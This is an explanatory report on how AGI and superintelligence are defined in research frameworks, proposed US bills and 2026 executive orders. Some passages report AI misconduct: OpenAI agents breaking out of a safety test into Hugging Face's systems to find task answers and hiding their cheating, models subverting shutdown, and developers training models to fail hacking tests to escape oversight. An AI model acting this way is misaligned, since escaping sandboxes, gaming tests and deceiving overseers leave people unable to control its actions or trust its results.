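"Superhuman" is the bottom row of the grid in both the narrow and general columns. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is superhuman at one task, while superintelligence requires the same standard across a wide range of tasks. A system that hacked better than every human but could do nothing else would be in the narrow column with AlphaFold. A law about "superhuman AI" based on this grid would have to specify which column it covers.

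*From AGI to ASI (2026)* sets a higher standard for superintelligence, requiring a system to outperform large groups of human experts on virtually all tasks. A model that outperforms every individual chemist would not meet this standard if a laboratory with a thousand chemists could still outperform it.

A general system reaches a level on the grid when it performs at that level or better on most cognitive tasks, rather than on average or on every task. Morris and colleagues expect the required share of tasks to be very high but probably not 100%, and they decline to specify the share or list the tasks. They place OpenAI's Charter definition of AGI near Virtuoso, while most older ideas of AGI fit Competent. Two people who agree on this grid and on the facts could therefore place the arrival of AGI two levels apart.

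The "most tasks" rule can hide a dangerous skill, just as an average can. A Competent general system may be superhuman at some tasks, and its level does not show which ones. Morris and colleagues warned that a system might be dangerous if it learned a lot of chemical engineering before it learned ethical reasoning, and they recommended that developers publish each model's mixture of levels.

In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel objected that the grid treats generality as all or nothing and proposed five grades instead, according to *Defining AI Agents* (2026). One grade requires an agent to operate successfully across the majority of human cognitive domains.

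### DeepMind's newer profile

In March 2026 DeepMind published a new list of ten abilities in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026). The first eight are perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (the ability to monitor one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The last two, problem solving and social cognition, combine the others.

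In this method, evaluators first test the system on private tasks for each ability. They then give the same tasks, under the same conditions, to a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school, and calculate what percentage of those people the system beats at each ability. The result is a profile of ten percentiles, with no overall score.

Burnell and colleagues write that a system that beats the median person in all ten abilities is likely to do well in many real-world settings, while one that falls below the median in even one ability has a significant weakness. In effect, this standard requires a system's weakest ability to be above the median. That is easier to meet than a standard requiring full marks in every ability, but either one could exclude the best hacker in the world because of poor social skills.

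*Measuring progress toward AGI* criticizes earlier efforts, including Hendrycks and colleagues', for covering too little of human cognition and lacking solid comparisons with human performance. But nobody could fully apply the paper's own framework when it came out. Its example profiles are hypothetical, and good tests were scarce for several abilities. In a blog post with the same title, Burnell and Kelly (2026) announced a contest with $200,000 in prizes for tests of learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition.

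The 2026 framework is closer to safety practice in one respect. Burnell and colleagues want evaluators to test the whole system, including its built-in tools, because that is what people use. They also distinguish what a system can do from what it tends to do, such as how readily it takes risks. They consider both necessary for release decisions, but the ten percentiles cover only what the system can do.

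### Why anyone wants a single number

Hendrycks and colleagues complain that the meaning of AGI shifts whenever AI masters another task, which they say leads to unproductive debates and hides how far away human-level AI is. With a fixed score, people can see that GPT-5 made a lot of progress but was still far from AGI. In *Do we already have AGI?*, Todd prefers Hendrycks and colleagues' list of ten abilities to the vague requirement that an AGI do "a wide range" of tasks.

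This is a decent argument for a fixed set of tests but a weaker one for adding up the results. Hendrycks and colleagues say they provide the total for convenience and recommend publishing the full profile with it. Fletcher and Khan (2026), in *Pathways to AGI*, compare such totals to IQ scores, which they consider a poor proxy for the variety of human competence. Still, a law that requires a company to do something needs a yes-or-no result, and a profile of ten numbers doesn't provide one without an added rule.

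### A procedure for judging definitions

Aguilera Briones makes the more basic objection that "AGI" has no single shared meaning for a score to measure. One definition is based on performance on chosen tasks, another on the effect on jobs, and another on parity with humans across their abilities. Better tests cannot settle a disagreement between people who are measuring different things.

Some claim that today's AI is already AGI because it beats a well-educated adult at many tasks. This could be true under a definition based on task performance, if the tasks are broad enough. Hendrycks and colleagues also use a well-educated adult as their standard, but they require parity in all ten abilities, and GPT-5 fell far short. The claim sounds strong because it applies the demanding label from their definition to a system that passed the easy test from the first.

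Rather than propose another definition, Aguilera Briones offers a procedure for judging the existing ones. The first part rates a definition as high, partial or low on five criteria:

- Could competent people agree on whether a system meets it?
- Does it require breadth, with the range of tasks fixed in advance?
- Does it make clear whether the system must act autonomously?
- Is the standard of comparison, such as "a well-educated adult," precise?
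- Will the same rule mean the same thing later?

| Definition | Testable | Broad | Clear on autonomy | Precise comparison | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks and colleagues | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |
| Morris and colleagues | Partial | High | High | Partial | Partial |
| OpenAI's Charter | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |

The second part audits power by recording who wrote the definition, who gains from a verdict, who certifies that a system qualifies, whether outsiders can check or appeal the decision, and who may change the rule. Aguilera Briones refuses to add up the ratings because a total would hide the disagreements that the procedure is supposed to expose.

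The audit is the more useful part. Under the early version of the contract between OpenAI and Microsoft, OpenAI had written the definition of AGI, could itself declare that AGI had been reached, and stood to gain from doing so. Better wording would not have fixed this. The ratings are less solid because Aguilera Briones chose the definitions, designed the criteria and did all the scoring. Aguilera Briones concedes this and calls for independent raters to test the procedure.

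The procedure also leaves the hardest decision, which definition to adopt, to a government or court. It can only expose a definition's weaknesses and the interests behind it. Aguilera Briones wants publicly accountable institutions to make that choice, and wants countries that import a definition to have the expertise to contest it.

The important distinction for safety rules is between adjudication and what Aguilera Briones calls "risk-gating." Adjudication settles whether AGI has arrived, and a false yes could wrongly end a contract or move markets. A risk-gating definition has to trigger protection early, so some false alarms are acceptable. The ratings in the table apply only to adjudication, so a definition could get five high marks and still be a bad trigger for safeguards. Aguilera Briones also limits the objection to claims and duties that depend on the word "AGI." A rule about finding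 software flaws, for example, can work without agreement on what general intelligence is.

### No known safety policy uses these scores

None of the leading developers' safety frameworks, including DeepMind's, uses the AGI Score or a DeepMind level to trigger safeguards. However, a US Senate bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, uses wording based on breadth of ability.

Morris and colleagues associated different risks with different levels, such as job losses with Expert AGI and extreme risks with Virtuoso AGI and superintelligence. They also noted that Anthropic had just published its first safety levels, and suggested that a future AGI benchmark include tests for the dangerous capabilities in those levels. A safety policy would have relied mostly on those added tests. A developer that learns its model can help make a pathogen knows to block requests about pathogens, but it can't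 tell from a total score of 57% which requests to block.

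## The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act and a rival federal bill

In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would permanently ban superintelligence in the United States. The bill defines superintelligence partly by breadth of ability. No published account of the bill mentions which abilities to test or what score would count, so a court or a new government department would probably have to decide. The bill would also ban particular dangerous skills and pause work on models trained with a lot of compute. Those two rules would affect the models of late 2026 much sooner than the ban on superintelligence would.

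### "Match or exceed," or just "exceed"?

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary Sanders and Casar released on September 3, gives two alternative definitions of superintelligence. A system qualifies if its capabilities "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across "a broad range of domains or tasks," or if someone could easily modify it to reach that level. It also qualifies if it could devise and carry out a plan to disempower humanity, for example by "overthrowing or undermining the U.S. government."

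The bill's full text was not yet public that day, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), and the sponsors' wording was also unsettled. A statement from Sanders' office, quoted in Gizmodo's *Bernie Sanders Calls for Global Ban on AI ‘Superintelligence’*, referred to systems that "surpass human intelligence."

The two lawmakers introduced the bill on September 23, and reports on that version all describe a system that exceeds human ability. The Associated Press story *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) describes a system that exceeds human cognitive ability, and Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) uses the same verb. *Sanders bill would ban superintelligence and create a Department of AI* (Stan, 2026) describes a system that beats human performance "in most domains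 or tasks."

The bill as introduced therefore very likely requires a system to outperform people. The sponsors also seem to have replaced "a broad range" with "most," which is stricter. All three reports paraphrase the definition, so the clause may contain qualifications they left out.

The change matters because most researchers use "AGI" to mean a system that matches people across a broad range of tasks. The September 3 wording from Sanders and Casar would therefore have banned AGI under the name of superintelligence, shortly before OpenAI described its own products as belonging to an "AGI era."

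### Could the models of late 2026 count as superintelligent?

Whether a model matches or exceeds "human" performance depends on which humans it is compared with. For instance, DeepMind's grid of AGI levels puts a system that matches the median skilled adult three levels below one that outperforms everyone. None of the accounts of the bill mentions a comparison group.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a court divides human cognition into ten domains and finds that a model beats the typical adult in eight, the typical professional in five, and every living person in two. The court reads "most" as six or more domains and "a broad range" as four or more.

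| Compared with | Domains in which the model is better | "Most domains" | "A broad range" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The typical adult | 8 | Banned | Banned |
| The typical professional | 5 | Legal | Banned |
| Every living person | 2 | Legal | Legal |

The comparison group affects the result more than the verb does here. Changing "match or exceed" to "exceed" would alter the result only in domains where the model and the people were about equal.

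Existing models fall somewhere in the middle of this table. On Hendrycks and colleagues' scale, GPT-5 already matched a well-educated adult in mathematics and in reading and writing. Later models are stronger, and a prosecutor could make a serious case that they cover "a broad range" if the comparison is with a typical adult. The case is weaker if the comparison is with professionals, since even Claude Fable 5.2 did as well as the freelancer on fewer than half of the projects in the Remote Labor Index.

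The phrase "domains or tasks" adds another difficulty, because the two counts can differ. A model might beat people at most short tasks, such as answering a question or fixing a function in a program, and still do worse than people in most domains when the work takes weeks. The number of domains also depends on how finely they are divided. If algebra, geometry and calculus are three domains rather than one, a model's skill in mathematics counts three times toward "most."

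The phrase "easily be modified" would extend the ban to systems that don't meet the definition of superintelligence when sold but could with small changes. This would stop a developer from avoiding the ban by leaving out a memory component that any customer could add in an afternoon, or by training the model to do badly on the relevant tests. But "easily" could refer to money, time or skill. An improvement that costs $10,000 and takes two days is easy for a company and hard for most individuals. The phrase also means that a model's legal status can change after release. If somebody publishes an easy way to give existing models reliable long-term memory, a model that was legal when released could become illegal without any change by its developer. The reports on the introduced bill don't mention this phrase, so the sponsors may have dropped it.

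The second definition concerns danger, so it could cover a system that was poor at music and at judging other people's feelings but still able to disempower humanity. By late 2026 nobody had shown that a model could do so. Evaluators couldn't test for this ability directly, because a model that passed would have disempowered humanity. They would have to infer it from separate skills, such as breaking into networks, avoiding shutdown and acquiring money, and judge whether a model could combine them. "Undermining the U.S. government" in the September summary was a far lower bar. A model that ran an effective disinformation campaign, or broke into one federal agency, might have met it.

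### The ban on "precursor" traits

The bill would also ban systems that aren't superintelligent. According to *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), a critical essay by Del Schlangen in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, the text defines a "superintelligence precursor characteristic" as any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence, and it lists six. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that displays even one of them. The ban would cover a company's internal use as well as public release.

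The first trait is the ability "to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. Another is the ability to get around restrictions and hack into computers. Roll Call also lists the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceive humans, and modify the system's own functions.

The definitions are domain-specific, and current models plausibly meet several of them. The sponsors wrote in their press release that today's models "can circumvent restrictions to hack into computers" and "can automate research to build smarter AI." Schlangen concludes that, by the sponsors' own description, the bill would outlaw the AI that leading companies already have.

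That conclusion is hard to dispute for hacking. OpenAI had found that its Astra model reached the company's Critical level for cybersecurity. In their September 3 announcement, the sponsors also pointed to an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Axios reports that over a thousand OpenAI agents broke out of a safety test and into Hugging Face's systems to look for the solution to their task. The agents tried to hide their cheating and acknowledged to one another that they were breaking their instructions, so the attack is also relevant to the deception trait. Deception is easy to find in any case, because almost any chatbot can write a convincing lie on request and the reports mention no minimum level of skill or harm.

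The research trait is less clear. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as models had between March 2024 and October 2025. It attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research and development. Schlangen thinks people could argue about whether a doubling is "great", but that "automate" needs no such judgment. This is slightly overstated, because "automate the process" could mean automating all of it or only part of it. If a company's models write and run the experiments but its staff choose which ones to run, the company has automated much of the work but still needs people.

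The words "could lead to" may widen the ban further. If the six traits are only examples, a court could add others. Long-term memory, which GPT-5 lacked, would be an obvious candidate. With a complete list, developers would at least know which traits to test for.

Testing creates its own problem because a developer usually discovers a model's skills after training it, when the company has already developed the system and possesses it. According to Sanders and Casar's summary, the new department would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as carrying out unauthorized cyberattacks or subverting shutdown commands. This suggests that a company could report what it found and fix it under supervision. The bill would be much fairer, and probably safer, if it stated plainly that a company that did so promptly had committed no crime, because developers otherwise have a reason not to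 test for these capabilities.

### What the bill would require

| What brings a system under the bill | Consequence | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| It is superintelligent under either definition | Ban on development and deployment; the department supervises its destruction | Permanent |
| It displays a precursor trait | Ban on developing, possessing, funding or deploying it | No end date reported |
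| Its training took 10^25 operations or more | Pause on development, then a federal charter for the company and approval for the system | The pause ends when the department is fully staffed and has set clear rules |

The pause uses an input-based definition, with a threshold of 10^25 operations, a figure Stan takes from the sponsors' section-by-section summary. The European Union's AI Act uses the same number to trigger documentation and testing requirements, whereas Sanders and Casar would use it to stop work at once. The threshold isn't high by 2026 standards. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, released in 2023, took about twice as many operations to train.

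Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems, and the compute rule would let a small model trained on 10^24 operations continue. But that model would still be illegal if it had a precursor trait. The trait rule covers dangerous models of any size, including small ones that have learned skills by training on the outputs of larger ones. The compute rule applies to large models before anyone knows what they can do.

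When the pause ends depends on politics. A president who disliked the bill could prolong the pause indefinitely by leaving the department half staffed, though this would anger the industry. The president could also staff it quickly with people who would write weak rules. After the pause, companies would submit plans before developing an advanced system and get final approval before releasing it.

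People who violate the bans could go to prison for up to 20 years, a maximum the sponsors compare to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face a "corporate death penalty," which MeriTalk explains as forced dissolution. According to Reason, the criminal penalties apply to reckless violations as well as intentional ones. In American criminal law, people act recklessly when they know of a substantial risk and go ahead anyway. A team that was surprised by its model's hacking skill might have a defense the first time, but it would be difficult for the team to claim surprise about the next, larger model.

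### Two earlier definitions of superintelligence

The bill followed an earlier call for a prohibition, the Statement on Superintelligence, which the nonprofit Future of Life Institute published in October 2025. The statement described superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks." It called for the ban to last until there was "broad scientific consensus" that developers could build superintelligence safely and controllably, along with "strong public buy-in." A draft bill on data centers from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office (2026) quotes this demand and names the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio among the statement's supporters.

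A month before the statement, Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. According to LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, the bill's requirements for superintelligence include matching or exceeding people across most domains and being able to operate autonomously and modify itself.

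| Text | Level compared with humans | Breadth | Other ways or conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement on Superintelligence | Significantly better than all humans | Essentially all cognitive tasks | None |
| Sanders–Casar summary, September 3 | Equal or better | A broad range of domains or tasks | *Or* able to disempower humanity |
| Sanders–Casar bill as reported, September 23 | Better | Most domains or tasks | *Or* able to destroy or disempower humanity |
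| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Equal or better | Most domains or tasks | *And* autonomous, *and* able to modify itself |

The statement has by far the highest bar. A system that beat every human at 80% of cognitive tasks would not meet it but would easily meet the Sanders–Casar definition. The signatories could set it that high because a public appeal doesn't have to hold up in court, and they wanted to stop companies from aiming at superintelligence in the first place. A law that used the same wording as its trigger would probably take effect too late.

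Hawley and Blumenthal's "and" makes their definition narrower than the Sanders–Casar one. It would exclude a highly capable system that answered questions but never acted by itself. Their definition doesn't trigger any ban, however. The bill's duties apply to developers of "advanced" systems, defined as those trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the Sanders–Casar figure. These developers would have to give the Department of Energy detailed information about their systems, including training and architecture. Under the text on congress.wiki, nobody could deploy an advanced system without complying, and violators would pay at least $1 million a day.

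The Energy Department would have 90 days to set up a testing program. According to Congress Docket, its tasks would include classified testing, attempts to break the systems' safeguards and plans for containing dangerous systems. The department would also help Congress assess the risks of superintelligence and propose options for regulating it. Officials would therefore use the definition of superintelligence to decide what to study, and a vague definition would work reasonably well for that. If they disagreed about whether a system qualified, they could include both opinions in the report without exposing anyone to a prison sentence.

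The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned of human extinction from AI, supported this approach. MIRI argued in *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* that disclosure before deployment would give the government badly needed knowledge of the most advanced systems. But if "deployment" means only commercial use, a company could train a dangerous model and use it internally for months before the ban on deployment affected it.

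### Anthropic's draft and the imminent-risk test

In October 2026 Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026), the bill would let the government block a model only if it showed a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Outside evaluators would not need a license. The draft would also have overridden some state laws, a provision Anthropic conceded was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite.

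This test is based on harm, so a model's breadth, economic value and training compute would matter only as evidence of it. The test resembles a risk threshold, and in principle it would produce fewer false alarms. A court could leave a very capable model with strong filters on the market but stop a weaker one that anyone could download and misuse.

The drawback of requiring an imminent risk is a later trigger. Suppose a developer starts training a large model in January and finds in April that it can break into secure networks. Staff use it internally from May, and the company releases it in August. In October, criminals begin using it to prepare an attack on a power grid. The Sanders–Casar pause would apply in January, and the ban on precursor traits by April at the latest. Hawley and Blumenthal would require disclosure before the August release. Under Anthropic's draft, the government could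 go to court in July if a planned release can itself create an imminent risk. If the harm itself has to be imminent, the government might have to wait until October, when many people would already have access to the model.

The draft also shifts the burden of proof. Under Sanders and Casar's approval system, a company would have to satisfy the department before releasing an advanced model, so inconclusive tests would block the release. Under Anthropic's, the company could go ahead if the tests were inconclusive. Tests for dangers that nobody has seen before are normally inconclusive, so the burden of proof could matter more than the definition.

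An imminent-risk test would also be hard to use in practice, because the developer has most of the evidence about what a model can do, and the government would need that evidence to persuade a judge. The test would work much better with compulsory disclosure like Hawley and Blumenthal's, plus enough government experts to understand what the companies disclosed.

A department that can withhold approval without proving anything could favor politically connected companies or punish ones that criticized the president. If the government had to go to court, a judge would at least demand reasons. But for a fast-moving danger, the government would need to be able to get a temporary order within days, on limited evidence, and argue the full case afterwards.

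### The argument over a broad ban

Supporters of the Sanders–Casar bill think it would be reckless to wait for proof of danger. Sanders told the Associated Press that a system smarter than people "could act independently of human control," and his office's announcement, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, presents the bill as a way to stop companies from building machines that humans cannot control. If such a system could resist being shut down, a law that took effect only after the system existed could not be enforced. This is the best reason for the precursor ban, which is meant to stop development while people are still clearly in charge.

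Several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill. Cappelletti quotes Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, who said that superintelligence could turn out very well or very badly and that people "shouldn't be playing such games." Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer speaking for himself, called an existential catastrophe the most likely outcome of the current path. Casar said that companies setting limits according to their own tolerance for risk "is not how this works in any other industry."

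Critics reply that the bill punishes people for what a system could do rather than for harm it has done. Schlangen also objects that the bill uses the term "recursive self-improvement" (AI that repeatedly designs better AI) only once and doesn't define it, even though Casar cites the bill when people ask how he would ban the process. American courts can strike down a criminal statute as too vague if ordinary people can't tell what it forbids, or if it lets police and prosecutors pick their targets freely. The phrase "most domains" is open to that challenge because the bill doesn't list the domains or specify a comparison group.

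The complaint about punishing mere capability is weaker than the complaint about vagueness. Laws against possessing nerve gas or an unlicensed bomb also apply before anyone gets hurt, and few people object, but those laws, unlike the bill, define the object precisely. Sanders and Casar could answer much of the criticism by letting the new department publish the tests and pass marks, and by reserving prison for people who violate the published rules. Officials would then make the hard choices, but developers would know them in advance.

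The bill may outlaw current models on purpose. Its sponsors cite the abilities of today's models as reasons for the bill, so they may well want companies to remove those abilities or withdraw the models. If so, the bill's title understates what it does. A voter who supports a ban on superintelligence might be surprised to lose a coding assistant because it can also hack into computers.

Some who share the sponsors' fears withheld support. Brendan Steinhauser, chief executive of the Alliance for Secure AI, said Sanders and Casar deserved credit for taking superintelligence seriously but that "a more measured approach is necessary." Others, including people in the industry, oppose a mandatory American pause unless China accepts limits too. The sponsors respond that the State Department should pursue an international ban at the same time, and Sanders points to Ronald Reagan's arms-control treaty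 with the Soviet Union. A treaty would need a definition that inspectors in both countries could check. "Exceeds human cognition" would be very difficult to check, so one proposed treaty limits compute instead. The word "superintelligence" had also become harder to use by then, because President Trump had started applying it to all AI.

### Where the proposals stand

The Sanders–Casar bill is S. 5493 in the Senate. Cappelletti thought it unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress that had struggled to agree on much milder rules. In an interview released on November 11, Casar suggested a "skinny bill" for the next Congress against recursive self-improvement alone, which he thought might attract some Republicans. Such a bill would not depend on whether AI exceeds people in most domains, but it would need to define self-improvement, which the current bill does not do.

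The Hawley–Blumenthal bill, S. 2938, went to the Senate Commerce Committee on the day its sponsors introduced it, according to U.S. Congress' *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025). It was still there in June 2026, and LegisLetter lists only one of the committee's 28 members as a cosponsor. Unless Congress passes them first, both bills will lapse when its current term ends on January 3, 2027, and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them. Anthropic's proposal was still a draft in October, when the company said it would make revisions.

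## Two US executive orders of 2026

In 2026 President Trump introduced two new federal terms for AI by executive order. Executive Order 14409, signed on June 2, created the term "covered frontier model" for AI models with advanced hacking abilities. Executive Order 14434, signed on September 29, directed federal agencies to call all AI "Super Intelligence." An executive order instructs federal agencies and can't change a statute, so neither order could create a new crime, as the proposed ban on superintelligence would.

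### Who designates a covered frontier model

The June order was a response to Mythos, a model whose hacking abilities Anthropic had announced in April. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave several agencies 60 days to develop a "classified benchmarking process" for the cyber abilities of AI models. They also had to set the threshold at which a model becomes a covered frontier model. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects secret government networks, decides whether a model qualifies after consulting other officials, including the president's science adviser.

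This definition is domain-specific. A model that could design a new biological virus but was poor at hacking would not qualify, no matter how many other human abilities it matched.

The law firm Ropes & Gray, in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), stresses that the decision belongs to the NSA, an intelligence agency, rather than to a civilian body such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The NSA probably knows more about real cyberattacks than any civilian agency. But NIST develops its AI standards with companies and researchers, who can challenge drafts, and the order gives NIST only a consulting role.

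A developer can't refuse the designation. The order provides no way to opt out of the NSA's assessment, and the agencies share results with developers only "as appropriate" (Breaking Defense, 2026). Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, complained that the NSA decides "through a classified benchmark you can't see or contest." The order contains no appeal procedure and, under a standard clause, creates no rights enforceable in court, so a developer would need some other law to challenge a designation.

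### What the label leads to

The label alone puts no duty on the developer. The order directed the agencies to design a voluntary framework in which a developer can ask whether a model under development qualifies, give the government early access to it, and help choose the "trusted partners" who get access next. The aim is to let critical infrastructure operators strengthen their defenses. Under a separate clause, nothing in this part of the order authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement." Under the order alone, a developer that knows its model is covered could therefore refuse access and still release the model immediately.

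Government access lasts up to 30 days. EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity* reports that a draft called for up to 90, and that industry representatives argued this would slow releases. The order counts the 30 days back from the planned release to "other trusted partners," although EDUCAUSE describes them as coming before public release. A developer that gave the government access on March 1 could release the model to selected banks and hospitals on March 31, and to the public either the next day or six months later. The order doesn't specify how long the partners should have the model before the public does, although that interval determines how many flaws they can fix before criminals get it too.

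Axios' *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), citing people briefed at the White House in August, reports that the framework limits employees' access to a model during the review and requires a high-security environment and detailed logs of who uses the model. Officials reportedly encouraged companies to submit models as close to public release as possible. A nearly finished model gives more realistic test results, but a review just before release starts too late to prevent accidents during testing, such as the OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face.

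### Did the government set the threshold?

The deadline was August 1. A White House official said the voluntary framework "was complete by the deadline," according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). This statement doesn't mention the benchmark or the threshold, which are a separate task in the order. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, treats the framework as the last action the order required. If that is right, the NSA had also finished its part, but the government has not publicly confirmed that the NSA did.

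No one has publicly identified a designated model either. The administration did not publish the framework, and which models the system covers was still an open question on October 13, when Conner (2026) reviewed it in *The Many Open Questions*.

The framework also seems to define a covered model differently from the order. Axios' sources say it refers to closed-source models with "state-of-the-art" capabilities and national security risks, and that it defines neither of these clearly. (A closed-source model is one whose weights the developer keeps private.)

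Whether a model is "state-of-the-art" depends on what other models can do. Suppose one company's model reaches the NSA's cyber threshold in March, and a second company's model matches it in October, when the first company already has a better one. The second model would not be state-of-the-art, even though it is as capable as the first was in March. A fixed threshold would cover both models, while the framework's wording might cover only the first. Axios' sources expect the framework to leave out many companies with less advanced systems.

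The framework excludes open models, which anyone can download. This is a strange gap, because early review would be worth more for open models than for closed ones. A developer can't recall an open model after release, and users can strip out its safeguards. Joseph Hoefer, a lobbyist, told Axios that the framework "was never going to be the right tool" for leading Chinese open models, since it depends on cooperation. He is surely right about China, but American companies release open models too. Administration officials told the industry in August that they were considering extending the framework to open models, according to Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*.

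### Was the review really voluntary?

The government restricted two companies' models before the framework was complete. On June 12, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which ended public access to them. Two weeks later, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners, saying the government had requested this. The administration approved a broad launch in July. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* recounts these events and concludes that the program is "voluntary" in name only. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) had already called it an involuntary preapproval regime in June.

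The clause against licensing did not prevent any of this. It means only that one section of the order doesn't authorize licensing, and the Commerce Department used export controls, a separate power. OpenAI was free to refuse the government's request, but the public had just lost access to a rival's best models, and refusing would have been a large commercial risk.

These events also weaken the role of the "covered frontier model" designation as a trigger for safeguards. The safeguards that affected the public most, a withdrawal and a limited release, took effect without any known designation. Officials acted because they decided that particular models were too dangerous. The Center for American Progress accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, but it objects to the undisclosed rules because they make favoritism easy to hide. It wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions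 subject to disclosure and court review.

### Arguments for and against a secret test

A hacking test is worth classifying because its tasks could show foreign governments which attacks the NSA worries about and which weaknesses it knows of. Secrecy also makes the test harder to cheat. A developer that knew the tasks could avoid the government's attention by training its model to fail them while keeping its other hacking skills.

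Both reasons apply to the tasks, but much less to the threshold and hardly at all to the rest of the framework, such as how the government picks trusted partners. The NSA could announce that a model qualifies if it can break into well-defended networks without human help, and still hide which networks are used for testing. OpenAI publishes its own cyber threshold in similar terms.

Without such an announcement, a developer can't predict whether the model it is training will be covered, so it can't plan its security or launch date accordingly. The public is worse off, because if the NSA director overlooked a dangerous model, or left one undesignated as a favor to its developer, outsiders would have no way to show it. They don't know the threshold or which models it has been applied to, so they can't count misses and false alarms.

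Developers that submit models to the government can also learn more about the secret threshold than others can. Suppose a developer has seven versions of a model, each a better hacker than the last, and the government tells it whether each version it submits qualifies. The developer first submits version 4. If that qualifies, it submits version 2, and if not, version 6. After a third submission, it knows which version is the first to qualify, or that none does, because three yes-or-no answers can distinguish eight possibilities. The government could prevent this by limiting submissions or withholding results, but developers would then get less of the help that the framework is supposed to offer.

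The companies that take part would therefore learn things that their smaller competitors can't. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft of the framework, while the preview largely left out open-source developers, as Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*. But the participating companies' advantage is only partial. Officials at the August meeting did not let them scan or photograph the final text, and the companies are essentially relying on memory, according to Axios' *Scoop: Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026).

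On balance, there is a strong case for keeping the tasks secret but a weak one for keeping the framework secret, because a company can't use framework rules, such as those on nondisclosure agreements, to train its model to fail a test.

### A new name for all AI

The September order is public and much easier to understand. It tells agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" in their letters, websites, reports and policy documents. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* that Trump had argued "artificial" made the technology sound fake. In a poll on his social network, also reported there, 65% of more than 50,000 votes favored the new name over "superior intelligence."

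The law firm Wiley explains in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026) that the order keeps the existing legal meaning of AI. A federal statute defines AI as a machine-based system that can, for objectives set by people, make predictions, recommendations or decisions that influence real or virtual environments. Many ordinary programs therefore now count as Super Intelligence in the government's vocabulary, including spam filters, which predict which messages are junk, and streaming services that recommend films.

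Both orders have defects as triggers for safeguards. The June order sets a level of ability in one dangerous skill, but nobody outside the process can check where that level is or which models have reached it. Anyone can apply the September definition, but it sets no level. A model counts as Super Intelligence from the day its developer builds it, regardless of its ability, so an agency can't use the term to decide when to require a safeguard.

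The order does call for a new legal definition, and it gave Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, 60 days, until November 28, to propose one, including any changes to the statutory definition of AI. No proposal was public in early December, though Kratsios may have submitted one privately. Wiley expects the proposal to build on his September 23 speech to the UN Security Council, in which he emphasized economic growth and national competitiveness and argued against new international bodies that could constrain innovation. A definition written mainly for those purposes may do little to identify dangerous systems.

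### If Congress regulates "super intelligence"

The new name changes no existing law. The trouble would start if Congress used it in a new one.

Suppose a statute borrowed the current definition of "super intelligence" and required federal approval before anyone released such a system. Read literally, it would cover a new spam filter. Regulators would get thousands of applications for harmless products and could overlook the few for dangerous models. A court might decide that Congress couldn't have meant this and read the law more narrowly, but it would then have to invent a threshold.

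A law limiting regulation could cause the same problem. If Congress barred the states from regulating super intelligence, voters might think the ban covered only a few extraordinary machines. Under the current definition, it would also override state rules on software that screens job applicants or sets credit scores.

Kratsios could propose a narrower definition, and Wiley lists existing laws that Congress might amend to match, including the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act and the authorizations for NIST's work on AI standards. But if Congress replaced "artificial intelligence" in those laws with a term that covered only the most capable systems, NIST could lose its explicit authority to write standards for ordinary AI. It would be safer to keep the old definition and add a separate one, with a stated level of ability, for whatever Congress wants to restrict.

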